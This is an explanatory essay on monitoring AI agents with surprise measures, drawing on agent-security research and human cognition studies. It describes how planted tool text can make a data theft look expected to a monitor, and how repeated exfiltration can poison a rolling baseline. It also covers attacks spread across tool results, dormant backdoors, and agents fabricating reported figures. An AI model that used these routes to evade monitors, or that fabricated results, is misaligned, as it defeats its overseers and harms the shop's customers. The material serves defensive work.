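A separate model is a better reference because it does not have to share the agent's altered aims. *Diff Mining* (2026) supports this with evidence from a related field, auditing models before use. The method compares the scores two models give to possible next tokens on the same texts. A second copy of the altered model would be useless for this because its scores would be the same. With two different models, the differences point to what one of them was fine-tuned to do, even when this was hidden among ordinary-looking examples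 in the training data.

The second model can be much smaller than the agent's. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used small open models to score actions proposed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all of them. But a monitor set up for one agent may not work for another.

The designer often has no choice, because the company that runs the agent's model doesn't release its probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 (23 per cent) returned token probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position.

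OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that the company's interface returned the log-probability of each token the model wrote, plus those of a few alternatives. That is enough to calculate surprisal but not exact entropy, which depends on the probability of every possible token. If the shop's 1,000 customer records were equally likely single tokens, a list of 20 would cover only 2 per cent of the probability.

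OpenAI's newer models are more restrictive about token probabilities ("logprobs"), according to users of its developer forum. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one writes that no "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem in text before answering) has offered them since o1-preview. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models return logprobs with reasoning switched off, but not when the output must follow a fixed format. *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* adds that they disappear when the model calls a function, which is when a monitor of actions needs them. The older GPT-4.1 nano accepts requests for up to 20 alternative tokens, as a user showed in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*.

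Even an interface that returns probabilities for the model's own output may not score an action under a changed context, such as one with the user's request removed. Kim and colleagues report that commercial interfaces typically don't support this. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can calculate all of these quantities, either for the agent or for a second model that scores the agent's actions.

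### Reading the request

If the owner writes "please send me the customer table", the probability of an export might rise to 0.95, which would lower the export's surprisal from 9.97 bits to 0.07. That resolves case 3. In case 2 nobody asked for the export, so its surprisal stays at 9.97 bits.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) built a detector around the same distinction. It learns to recognise both plans that don't suit the task and plans whose steps don't fit together. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad plans, its F1 was between 0.88 and 0.94, while standard detectors that learned without labelled examples reached at most 0.69.

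But users aren't always entitled to what they ask for. If an employee requests the customer table so they can sell it, the export again scores 0.07 bits. In case 4 the user is the thief, and asking for a refund only makes the refund more expected.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby et al., 2026) therefore compares an agent's behaviour with its purpose. A language model reads the organisation's policies, the agent's role description and the agent's configuration, then writes a profile of permitted tasks, tools and data. If these sources conflict, the policies take priority, followed by the role description. The model needs to rewrite the profile only when a source changes.

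They tested the profile on 10,536 completed runs from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks also used to test MELON. GPT-4o scored each run for maliciousness, so this tested judging rather than surprise, but it shows how much the reference can matter.

| What the monitor compared the run with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific to the agent | 0.843 |
| The agent's raw configuration | 0.897 |
| The user's request, using a monitor called AlignmentCheck | 0.909 |
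| The profile of the agent's purpose | 0.949 |

The evidence that the profile works better than the request is weaker than the evidence that it works better than the raw configuration. All four monitors could read the request, and AlignmentCheck is a separately designed system, so the difference may not come from the reference alone. At a fixed threshold, 96 per cent of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, compared with 76 per cent of the profile's, though the profile caught slightly more attacks. Only 97 runs contained no attack, so most of the harmless cases were failed attacks rather than ordinary work.

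### When planted text makes a theft look expected

Giving the monitor more context can also help an attacker. If a customer's file says that company policy requires an export, a healthy model that reads the file may also assign a high probability to the export. The monitor then gives the theft a surprise score of only 0.15 bits.

Hiding tool results from the monitor prevents this, but it also hides good reasons for acting. Suppose an order record shows that a parcel was lost, which raises the probability of a refund from 0.02 to 0.70. A monitor that can't read the record assigns the refund 5.64 bits of surprise instead of 0.51. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes asking whether the user's task would still justify the action if outside text could supply facts but not direct the agent. It warns that an attacker can easily manipulate a monitor that asks only whether the action is plausible.

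CausalArmor measures the influence of each piece of text. For an action Y, a context C and a piece of text X, the influence is

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

The influence of a text X on an action is the amount by which X lowers the action's surprisal. The owner's request raises the export's probability from 0.001 to 0.95, so its influence is 9.89 bits. Planted instructions that raise it to 0.90 have an influence of 9.81 bits, while the customer's question about a parcel has almost none. The export is probable in both cases, but the influence comes from the owner's request in the first and from the planted instructions in the second. MELON makes a similar comparison by removing the user's task, whereas CausalArmor also removes each tool result in turn to find the text responsible.

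CausalArmor makes this check only before actions with serious effects, such as sending or writing data. If a tool result has more influence on the action than the user's request does, a language model removes the suspicious instructions from the result. The system also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading those instructions, and the agent then chooses an action again. The lost-parcel record might trigger this process too, but the refund could still go ahead if the language model left the record's facts in place.

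Kim and colleagues tested the system on simulated retail tasks in which an attacker could read the conversation and adapt. With Gemini 3 Pro, the system cut the attacks' success rate from 89 to 4 per cent. When there was no attack, it lowered the agent's task completion rate from 74 to 71 per cent and made the agent take 38 per cent longer. They acknowledge that an attacker could spread instructions over several tool results, so that removing any one result changes little.

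*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent predict its next tool before it sees the result of its current call, so text planted in that result can't affect the prediction. The agent names one to three possible tools at each step. Across three models, these predictions held in 59 to 72 per cent of cases without an attack and 54 to 70 per cent with one. Plans made at the start of the task held in only 10 to 16 per cent of cases without an attack, and never with one.

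Even the better predictions fail too often to justify an alarm every time the agent picks an unexpected tool. ActGuard therefore treats an unexpected tool as a reason to search for outside text that caused the choice, and a second model decides whether that text is malicious. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, this cut the attacks' success rate from 51 to 2 per cent on a set of long tasks. Predicting tools isn't enough, because an attacker can leave the expected tool in place and change a detail such as the account number. When the researchers removed a separate check on such details, the attacks' success rate on one group of tasks rose from 3 to 24.5 per cent.

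### Learning from healthy runs

If a monitor takes its expectations from a record of the agent's past actions, planted text can't alter them. But the record mixes different kinds of work. If the shop's agent exports the table in half of its accounting tasks but almost never when answering customers, a single average will be wrong for both. *MI9* (2025) keeps a separate baseline for each goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests running the agent repeatedly to find its normal range of behaviour given the type of scenario and what has already happened in the run.

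Narrower baselines contain less data. Suppose the monitor adds 1 to the count of each of three actions, as ProbGuard does for moves between states. After 1,000 steps without an export, an export has an estimated probability of 1/1,003 and a surprisal of 9.97 bits. If the monitor has only 20 such steps for this kind of task, the probability is 1/23 and the surprisal is 4.52 bits. For new goals, MI9 borrows baselines from similar goals where it can and otherwise starts with cautious thresholds.

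*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current software for deploying agents doesn't keep baselines between sessions. It also argues that such baselines can't detect a dormant backdoor, even after it is triggered, unless the defender knows the trigger. The second claim seems too strong. If a trigger makes the agent export the customer table, that export is improbable given the agent's past healthy behavior, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. The argument does hold if the trigger makes the agent issue a refund, which looks like ordinary work. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) raised the same concern, that advanced AI systems might learn to blend in with normal activity.

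### Baselines that go stale or learn from misconduct

A fixed baseline goes out of date when the shop gives its agent new work. It can also go out of date when the provider changes the model without telling the shop. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to 189 model endpoints every hour and watched the returned probabilities for sudden shifts. Over about four months they found 37 suspected changes that providers had not announced, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, though one said it makes changes regularly.

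Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It suggests weekly rolling windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

A rolling baseline can make repeated theft look normal. Suppose the shop's monitor uses the last 1,000 steps, which contain no exports, and raises an alarm at 9 bits. The first stolen table scores 9.97 bits. If that export enters the record, the second scores 8.97 bits and raises no alarm. The 21st scores 5.58 bits and the 101st only 3.31, provided they all fall within the same 1,000 steps.

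Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated a slower change. An agent's use of low-risk tools fell gradually from 75 to 15 per cent of its actions, without breaking any rule. The score from a detector with a rolling baseline, which kept learning, peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 as the baseline adapted to the change. A score using a frozen baseline kept rising, to 0.217 by the end. The two scores use different scales, and the rolling-baseline score still ended higher in two of three scenarios. The simulation is evidence that a rolling baseline can lose a signal, but not that a frozen one is more sensitive.

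Contaminated training data can also seriously damage a monitor before it goes into service. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed, then retrained them after mixing attack records into the supposedly normal data. Adding attack records equal to 1 per cent of the normal data cut the F1 of the best detector, a neural network that reads sequences, from 0.881 to 0.440. A method that compares each record with its nearest neighbours fell from 0.876 to 0.398. Four others, including one based on principal component analysis, lost at most 0.068 even in their worst test, but they started with lower scores, from 0.73 to 0.81. The researchers set every threshold using correctly labelled data, which an operator might not have.

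Contamination isn't always easy. In one experiment with artificial signals, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that making a detector accept a large change took more poisoned samples than there were training samples.

The thresholds in cloud providers' guidance suit totals and averages better than single actions. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations from the baseline and a critical alert at three. If a measurement followed a bell curve and the monitor checked it every hour for unusually high and low values, chance alone would produce about one warning a day and one critical alert every two weeks. The guidance also suggests an alert when tool calls reach three times their usual rate. That could catch an agent stuck in a loop, but stealing one table adds only one call.

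The service described in Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* uses lightweight statistical detectors to select unusual sessions, then analyzes those sessions further to determine whether they are threats. The overview doesn't specify a baseline period or threshold. The service works from logs, separately from the running agent, so it doesn't delay the agent but can't block its actions.

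A shop can use both a fixed baseline and a rolling one. The rolling baseline can detect sudden changes, while the fixed baseline shows how far the agent has moved since someone last approved its behaviour. When the two diverge, a person can check the new behaviour before adding it to the fixed baseline. The shop should also keep flagged actions out of the rolling baseline until someone has reviewed them, because including a theft would make later thefts harder to detect.

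## What experiments on human surprise favour

Like a monitor with a rolling baseline, people can treat an unexpected event as a fluke or change what they expect in future. Psychologists have compared measures of surprise by how well each predicts people's reaction times, learning, brain activity and sense of when one event ends and another begins. Improbability predicts people's immediate reactions well. Learning and the sense of event boundaries seem to depend more on changes in belief or prediction, though some of the evidence conflicts.

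### Flukes and lasting changes

O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*, designed a task in which an event could be improbable without being a reason to change expectations. Seventeen people looked at a cross in the centre of a screen until a dot appeared somewhere on a circle around it, then moved their eyes to the dot as fast as they could. For 10 to 20 trials, coloured dots appeared in roughly the same place. Then the colour changed and the dots appeared in a new area. A quarter of all dots were grey and appeared at random locations. Participants knew that a new colour meant a new area and that grey dots gave no clue to where later dots would be.

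A grey dot on the far side of the circle and the first dot of a new colour were therefore both improbable, but only the second was worth learning from. People took longer than usual to reach either kind, with no significant difference between the two. But after a grey dot, they reached the next dot in 408 milliseconds on average, practically the same as the 402 milliseconds for expected dots. If they had started expecting dots near the grey one, they should have been slower. They looked at the first dot of a new colour for longer than at a grey dot.

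The team used a model that learned from the same dots to calculate each dot's surprisal and how much it should have changed a participant's expectations. They measured the change as the KL divergence between predictions of the dot's position before and after the update. This measure is closer to postdictive surprise than to a change in beliefs about hidden causes. Pupils widened more after dots with high surprisal, but were relatively smaller after dots that called for a large update. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 18 people kept their eyes still. In brain scans, surprisal was associated with activity in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to control eye movements, and updating with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex.

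The behavioural result is more secure than the physiological ones. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* reports that activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex reflected updating in two studies but surprise in another, which found no region that responded to updating alone. *Seeing the Error in my “Bayes”* (2022) reports that children's pupil responses varied with how much their beliefs changed. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that wider pupils in learning tasks may reflect uncertainty. In their task, a new colour reduced uncertainty because it showed where the next dots would be.

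Electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) also suggest that the brain responds to more than one kind of surprise. Kolossa and colleagues introduced postdictive surprise in a 2015 EEG study that used a task with urns and balls. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* summarises earlier findings that surprisal was associated with a brain wave called the P3 towards the back of the head, and Bayesian surprise with the P3 nearer the front.

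In *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning*, which used sequences of touch stimuli, confidence-corrected surprise best described brain responses from about 70 milliseconds. A weaker effect of Bayesian surprise appeared later, between 140 and 180 milliseconds. This order makes sense because an observer can calculate confidence-corrected surprise before updating any beliefs.

### Where one event ends and the next begins

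Researchers can also compare the measures by asking people to mark event boundaries, such as the moment when someone finishes making coffee and starts washing up. An influential theory holds that people perceive a new event when their prediction errors rise sharply. The evidence supports this theory with some measures of prediction error but not with others.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Event Segmentation In Story Listening Using Deep Language Models*, used GPT-2 to predict each next word of three stories. They calculated the surprisal of each word, the entropy of each prediction and a KL divergence, then compared these with the boundaries that listeners marked. In the full article, *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023), boundaries followed rises in the KL divergence, which they called Bayesian surprise, but not rises in surprisal.

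However, the team measured change between successive next-word predictions, which can differ greatly from a change in beliefs about hidden causes. After "salt and", a model predicts "pepper". Once "pepper" arrives, it predicts something else, perhaps a verb, so the prediction has changed almost completely even though the listener has learned nothing.

A monitor that copied this measure could score a routine step higher than an unusual one. Suppose the shop's agent starts with the usual prediction (read order 0.970, reply 0.029, export 0.001). After it reads the order, the prediction becomes reply 0.95, read order 0.04 and export 0.01. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 4.6 bits, even though reading the order was routine. If the agent instead exports the table and the prediction for its next action stays the same, the export scores 0. The story experiment is therefore good evidence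 that surprisal doesn't capture something people notice, but weak evidence for using this measure in a monitor.

In *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing*, Antony, Hartshorne and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring changes in a single belief. They tracked how much each team's probability of winning changed as basketball fans watched games. Surprises that went against current beliefs predicted where the fans divided the game into events. If a team has an 80 per cent chance of winning, for example, a basket that cuts its chance to 65 per cent goes against current beliefs, while one that raises it to 95 per cent supports them. Bayesian surprise by itself doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

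Uncertainty did well as a signal of event boundaries in *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, an *eLife* study. Thirty people marked boundaries in four videos of everyday activities, with events lasting 21 seconds on average. Another 45 watched the videos in a brain scanner. The researchers compared the marked boundaries with those from two computer models that predicted how each scene would continue. One model began a new event when the scene differed too much from its prediction, and the other when its predictions became too uncertain. The second model measured uncertainty by how much 32 predictions varied when random parts of its network were switched off. This variation is closer to what earlier sections called ignorance than to predictive entropy, which also includes acceptable variety.

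Each model helped predict people's boundaries even after the analysis accounted for the other, but uncertainty was the stronger predictor. Its t statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, was 14.32, compared with 5.14 for prediction error. Together they explained about 20 per cent of the variation in people's boundaries. No model could have explained more than about 36 per cent, because people's judgements were only moderately reliable.

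The scans also suggested two partly separate processes. Boundaries from prediction error were associated with changes in activity patterns in the lower side of the prefrontal cortex, and those from uncertainty with changes in parietal areas involved in attention. Some regions changed with both kinds of boundary, but at different times.

This is the best human evidence here for tracking uncertainty, which has the advantage that it can rise before a new event begins. But a boundary between events needn't be surprising or dangerous. When someone finishes washing up, a viewer may have no idea what comes next and still find nothing odd. The shop's agent would produce similar uncertainty whenever it finished with one customer and waited for another. A monitor could use this uncertainty to divide a long log into separate jobs, but it would be a poor reason to raise an alarm.

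### Single words and longer passages

Researchers also have to decide how much of a story to predict at once. In Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain*, two groups of 30 people each listened to a story and moved a slider to show how surprised they were. The researchers divided the stories into 61 and 36 events. They gave the text one word at a time to a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and had it continue the story 30 times from each point.

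They measured surprise as the distance between the model's internal representations of the predicted text and the real text. Unlike surprisal, this measure can be low for a passage that the model predicted in different words. The table shows the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, between the measure's average over each event and the listeners' ratings.

| Story | Predicting one word | Predicting 20 words |
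|---|---|---|
| *Paranoia* | 0.379 | 0.383 |
| *How to draw* | −0.462 | 0.689 |

The 20-word predictions matched the ratings in both stories. The one-word predictions matched them equally well in the first story, but in the second, events that they scored as more surprising tended to surprise listeners less. But a longer span wasn't always better. For *Paranoia*, the researchers also estimated surprise from the brain scans of 22 other listeners. These estimates correlated significantly with the model's surprise over 10 and 20 words, but not over one or 30.

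The experiment used only two stories, so it can't establish the best length. It also doesn't show that people ignore single words. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reports that brain activity rises with a word's surprisal about 400 milliseconds after the word begins. People can register an odd word without concluding that anything surprising has happened in the story. Similarly, a monitor that scores individual tokens can give a rare surname a high score when nothing surprising has happened.

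### New, unexpected or hard to explain

Many surprising events are also new, so researchers have to work out whether novelty itself matters. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that novelty probably has no effect of its own. People can be surprised by familiar things, such as a quiz answer they have already seen among the options, or a picture that stays the same after the experimenter has announced a change. More novel events do tend to be more surprising, but this may be because they contradict more expectations. If people expect a red square and see a yellow circle, the picture contradicts their expectations about both colour and shape.

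The opposite case, something new but fully expected, may be impossible to create. A person who expects a green bar in the next trial must already have some idea of a green bar, so the bar is no longer new in the relevant sense when it appears.

Tasks with several steps can also separate novelty from surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the kind of task Xu and colleagues used in 2021, in which people click on discs to move between pictures. Once someone has learned that a disc leads from a cup to a light bulb, any other picture is surprising there, even one the person has often seen elsewhere. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite Xu's study among those suggesting that people rely less on old expectations after a surprise. This is another reason for a monitor to keep separate baselines for different kinds of task.

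Foster and Keane argue that surprise reflects how difficult an event is to explain. This fits the finding that people are less surprised by an outcome when they learn its cause, but Reisenzein and colleagues consider the evidence for the theory inconclusive. They propose that surprise comes first and prompts people to look for an explanation. In two experiments, people rating pictures of faces suddenly saw a secretly taken photograph of themselves. Most said they had looked for an explanation, and most either searched for the hidden camera or asked the experimenter about it. On this account, how long people investigate an event depends on how hard it is to explain, the time available, and the likely benefits and drawbacks.

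Their account could also explain why rain after a sunny forecast surprised people more than equally improbable rain in a place where it rains once a week. An unexpected event can contradict background beliefs as well as a specific prediction. Rain after a sunny forecast contradicts the belief that forecasts are reliable. A likelihood ratio or Bayesian surprise could capture this difference if the observer's hypotheses covered the forecaster's reliability.

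### Why a good fit may not settle the question

If two measures of surprise always rise together, a good fit to one doesn't rule out the other. Modirshanechi and colleagues showed that some pairs of measures rise together only under certain conditions, which common experiments often meet.

One such pair is surprisal and Bayes factor surprise, the ratio of an observation's probability under the starting beliefs to its probability now. If the starting beliefs give every possible observation the same probability c (a flat prior prediction), then

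S_BF = c / P(y; πᵗ) = c × 2^S

where S is the surprisal in bits under current beliefs. Since c is constant, the two measures always put observations in the same order. If the shop's agent can read an order, reply or export, and the monitor started by treating these as equally likely, the surprisals are 0.04, 5.11 and 9.97 bits and the Bayes factors are 0.34, 11.5 and 333.

An experimenter can tell the measures apart only if the starting beliefs favour some observations over others. Suppose a monitor now assigns a refund and an export a probability of 0.01 each, but its starting beliefs gave the refund 0.3 and the export 0.001. Both actions have a surprisal of 6.64 bits, but the Bayes factor is 30 for the refund and 0.1 for the export, because only the refund is more probable under the starting beliefs than under the current ones.

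Modirshanechi and colleagues checked 13 kinds of task from published experiments and found that the starting prediction was flat in 11, including the tasks used by O'Reilly and Xu. Kolossa's urn task was one of the two exceptions. A study that reported a good fit for surprisal in one of the 11 tasks may therefore have found equally good evidence for Bayes factor surprise. Even when the starting prediction is slightly uneven, the difference between these two measures may be too small to detect. A flat prediction doesn't undermine O'Reilly's comparison of surprisal with updating, because those measures can still disagree.

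Experiments with two outcomes have a similar problem with expectation contrast. If the less likely outcome has probability p, the other has probability 1 − p, so their probabilities differ by 1 − 2p. As p falls, both this difference and the surprisal rise. An experiment that measures reactions only to the less likely outcome therefore can't show whether people respond to the contrast or to the surprisal.

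These equivalences don't necessarily hold for an agent. Opening one of 1,000 customer records has a surprisal of 9.97 bits but a Bayes factor of only 1, because the constant c is 0.001 at that step instead of 0.333. Laboratory tasks can hide this difference because they usually keep the set of outcomes fixed, but it matters a great deal when an agent's options change from step to step.

Reisenzein and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested Bayesian surprise against people's ratings of how surprised they felt. Itti and Baldi's well-known study tested it against where people looked.

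### What a monitor can borrow

Human surprise directs attention before a person has worked out whether an event matters. In experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues review, people tapped a key about eight times a second. When an unexpected object appeared on a screen, it interrupted their tapping as early as 200 milliseconds later, even though their instructions at that moment were to continue. In other experiments, unexpected pleasant and unpleasant pictures were equally surprising, but people responded more slowly after the unpleasant ones. Reisenzein and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence that people separately check what an event means for their well-being.

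This resembles a monitor that uses surprise to choose which actions a judge should examine for harm, but it doesn't support relying on surprise alone. If unpleasant pictures are no more surprising than pleasant ones, there is little reason to expect a monitor modelled on human surprise to distinguish a theft from an unusual but legitimate request.

The experiment with coloured dots shows the value of separating flukes from lasting changes, but participants could do this because they knew what the colours meant. A shop could give its monitor similar information. If the owner approves an export as a one-off, the monitor can accept it without treating future exports as normal, but it should change its expectations if the owner adds monthly exports to the agent's duties.

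Without such labels, a monitor might wait to see whether the unusual behaviour continues. That works for learning where dots will appear, but a thief may need only one export. The monitor should therefore decide separately whether to learn from an action and whether to investigate it. An unexplained export may need immediate investigation even if it is a poor guide to the agent's next 100 actions.

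Zhang's results suggest that monitors should score stretches of an agent's work as well as single tokens or actions. At each step, a second model could predict the agent's next ten actions several times, and the monitor could compare these predictions with what the agent then did. After a customer asks about a parcel, the predictions would normally include a reply. If the agent instead opened ten customer records in a row, its actions would differ from the predictions, even if opening each record was unremarkable.

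The amount of computation would depend on how often the monitor made predictions. For the longer story, generating 30 continuations from almost every one of its 3,451 words produces about 100,000 continuations for each prediction length. For an agent that takes 40 steps, the monitor would need only 1,200, though each would be longer than a few words. Delay is the larger drawback, because the monitor can't compare ten predicted actions with ten real ones until the agent has taken them. Scoring longer stretches could reveal that the agent is copying records one at a time, but the score would come too late to stop an export.

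## How the signals compare in tests on AI agents

Experiments on people can suggest what a monitor should measure, but not how often that measure would catch an AI agent going wrong. Several research teams tested this on agents in 2026, and their results depend heavily on the kind of failure. An agent can fail by accident, for example because a tool returns an error. An attacker can manipulate it, for example with planted instructions. It can also misbehave without being attacked, by doing things its user or developer hasn't allowed. Most of the tests concern accidents. The best evidence about misbehaviour comes from real incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026.

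### When a shop's agent reads false information

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, studied what happens when a tool gives a shop's agent bad information. They used simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent has 16 tools. In 53 tasks, they took the result of one order lookup partway through and altered it in up to three ways:

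- They replaced the result with an error message (53 tasks).
- They changed the order's status to another valid status (46 tasks).
- They swapped the identifier of the payment method for one that looked valid but didn't belong to the customer (37 tasks).

The researchers compared each altered result with the true one at the same point in the same task. The probabilities came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

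The team calculated two surprisals for each result. One uses only the tool's format, meaning the description of what the tool returns. The other also uses the history, which includes the shop's policy, the customer's messages and all earlier tool calls and results:

S₀(x) = −(1/n) log P(x | format)

S₁(x) = −(1/n) log P(x | format and history)

G(x) = S₁(x) − S₀(x)

Here x is the result and n is its number of tokens. The gap G is normally negative, because knowing the history makes a true result easier to predict. If the customer's payment identifier has already appeared in the conversation, its tokens might average 3 bits of surprise given only the format and 0.2 bits given the history, so the gap is −2.8. A false identifier might also average 3 bits given only the format but 2.5 bits given the history, which raises the gap to −0.5. The gap is the likelihood ratio described earlier, measured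 per token, and the rival is a model that knows the format but not the history.

Xu and colleagues also measured action entropy after the agent read the result. They counted 17 possible actions, one for each tool and one for replying to the customer, so the maximum entropy is 4.09 bits.

| Alteration | S₀ rose | Gap rose | Most probable next action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
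| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |
| False payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |

The last column covers only tasks in which the agent was not already almost certain what to do next.

Error messages were easy to detect from the format alone. False payment identifiers fitted the format, but the gap rose in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct identifier had appeared earlier, and in none of the six where it hadn't. For false order statuses, the gap didn't consistently rise or fall. These statuses contradicted either the customer's description of the order in ordinary words or only what the shop's policy implied, and the model's probabilities didn't reliably reflect these contradictions.

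Action entropy was not much help. With true results, the agent was already nearly certain of its next action, with a median entropy of about 0.007 bits. An error message cut entropy almost to zero in 15 of the 22 tasks where the agent had shown some uncertainty, and the agent generally became more likely to check the records again. Checking again is a sensible response to an error, but a monitor that tracks only entropy would not flag a problem. A false status raised entropy sharply in a few tasks, once by 1.73 bits. At later steps, the typical change was almost zero for every alteration.

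The false statuses, which surprisal failed to detect, were also the kind of false information most likely to push the agent into a consequential action. Over the rest of the task, they changed the agent's most probable action 15 times. Nine of those changes were towards actions that alter something in the shop's systems, and none was towards checking the records. After error messages, 16 of 28 changes were towards checking.

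A change in the agent's next action is a crude form of postdictive surprise, because it shows how much the result altered a prediction. But a deployed monitor couldn't measure either this change or the gap in the way Xu and colleagues did, since it wouldn't have the true result for comparison. The counts show that the gap usually rose for a false identifier, but not how well a single threshold would separate false identifiers from true ones.

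The team also made the agent follow a prepared sequence of actions, so the experiment shows what it was likely to do next but not whether it would have recovered. They predict, but have not tested, that a plausible false note about the returns policy would not show up in either the gap or the action probabilities if it contradicted nothing the agent had read.

### Adding up small prediction errors

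A run can also go wrong gradually, without any one step looking strange. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) introduces a monitor for such failures and tests it on 2,823 agent runs. The agents used three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The monitor describes each step with three groups of numbers. One represents the content of the agent's text, another summarises its token surprisals, and the third records details such as which tool the agent used, how long the step took and whether there was an error. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the numbers for the next step. The monitor measures surprise as the prediction error, scaled by the errors that are normal in healthy runs.

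For each group, the monitor then keeps a running sum (CUSUM) like the one Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied to the tokens of a prompt, but it adds up the standardised errors of whole steps. Suppose the monitor subtracts 0.5 at each step to allow for ordinary variation, and the alarm threshold is 4. A single error of 3 raises the sum from 0 to 2.5. If the next errors are 0, the sum falls to 2, then 1.5, and never reaches the threshold. Five errors of 1.5 in a row raise the sum from 0 to 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 5, which sets off the alarm even though each error is half as large as the single one.

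The monitor raises an alarm when any of the three sums passes a threshold based on the highest sums reached in healthy runs. Dubey keeps the sums separate because a change in a small group, such as the surprisal figures, would nearly disappear in an average over all the numbers.

Accumulating evidence across steps helps most when the failure lasts. Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with a simpler detector that scores each step without remembering earlier ones. The monitor caught 9 percentage points more failures than the detector when the run lasted no more than three steps after the failure began, and 40 points more when it lasted at least nine. Stealing a customer table takes one step, so the monitor would have little evidence to accumulate.

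The monitor caught between 48 and 100 per cent of loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20 per cent of cases in which the agent retrieved the wrong document. A test on runs collected by another project showed that AUROC can be misleading. The monitor had a respectable AUROC of 0.745, but caught only 4.8 per cent of the failures at a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of healthy runs.

### What surprisal added, and what recalibration restored

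Dubey removed token surprisal from the monitor on four datasets, and the AUROC changed by 0.000. This result is useful to anyone whose provider withholds the token probabilities needed to compute surprisal.

The result shows that the four figures Dubey's monitor uses to summarize each step's surprisals were redundant for detecting these failures when the monitor could read the rest of the log. Surprisal may still contain information about failure. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, produces unusually predictable tokens, but the monitor already measures the repeated text and tool calls. The summary figures may also hide one important token among many ordinary ones.

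Changing the reference distribution mattered far more. Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model, Qwen 2.5, and used it on another, Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, hardly better than guessing, and the monitor flagged 75 per cent of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885. Surprise was measured the same way both times, so the improvement came from changing the runs used to define normal behaviour. A monitor could therefore stop working if a provider replaces the model without notice, though the many false alarms would probably alert someone.

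Dubey also tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, could judge the runs. In a sample of 161 prompts, it caught 55 per cent of failures and flagged 5 per cent of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18 per cent of those in which the agent was reading corrupted information. On the same dataset, the monitor caught every case of corrupted information.

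This is a good reason to use both a surprise score and a judge, but not necessarily one after the other. If the score selects steps and the judge makes the final decision, the judge can dismiss corrupted cases that the score correctly selected. Dubey simulated such a system with a judge assumed to catch 90 per cent of failures. The system found 82 per cent of what the judge would have found by reading every step. With the judge's measured error rates, that fell to 43 per cent. Letting either detector raise an alarm would avoid this problem but would cause more false alarms.

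### Fabricated figures

Sometimes an agent invents a figure instead of using the one a tool returned. The tool calls, timing and style of the reply can all remain normal, so a behaviour monitor has nothing to detect. In an example that Dubey shows in full, the running sum stayed flat.

There is little data on how well the monitor detects fabrication, because the agents rarely invented anything. In 30 runs without deliberately introduced faults, the agents fabricated three counts, and the monitor caught one. It also flagged 36 per cent of healthy runs in that setting, so the one success may have been luck. Dubey makes no claim about how often such a monitor would detect fabrication.

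Simple rules did much better than the monitor. One rule recalculates the agent's reported total from the tool results it received, and another checks that the agent made every tool call the task required. Together they caught 96 per cent of failures in one set of runs, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54 per cent and flagged 17 per cent of the healthy runs. Dubey had written the rules after looking at failures in that set, so a fair test needed new data. In 120 later runs, the rules caught 93 per cent of failures, again with no false alarms.

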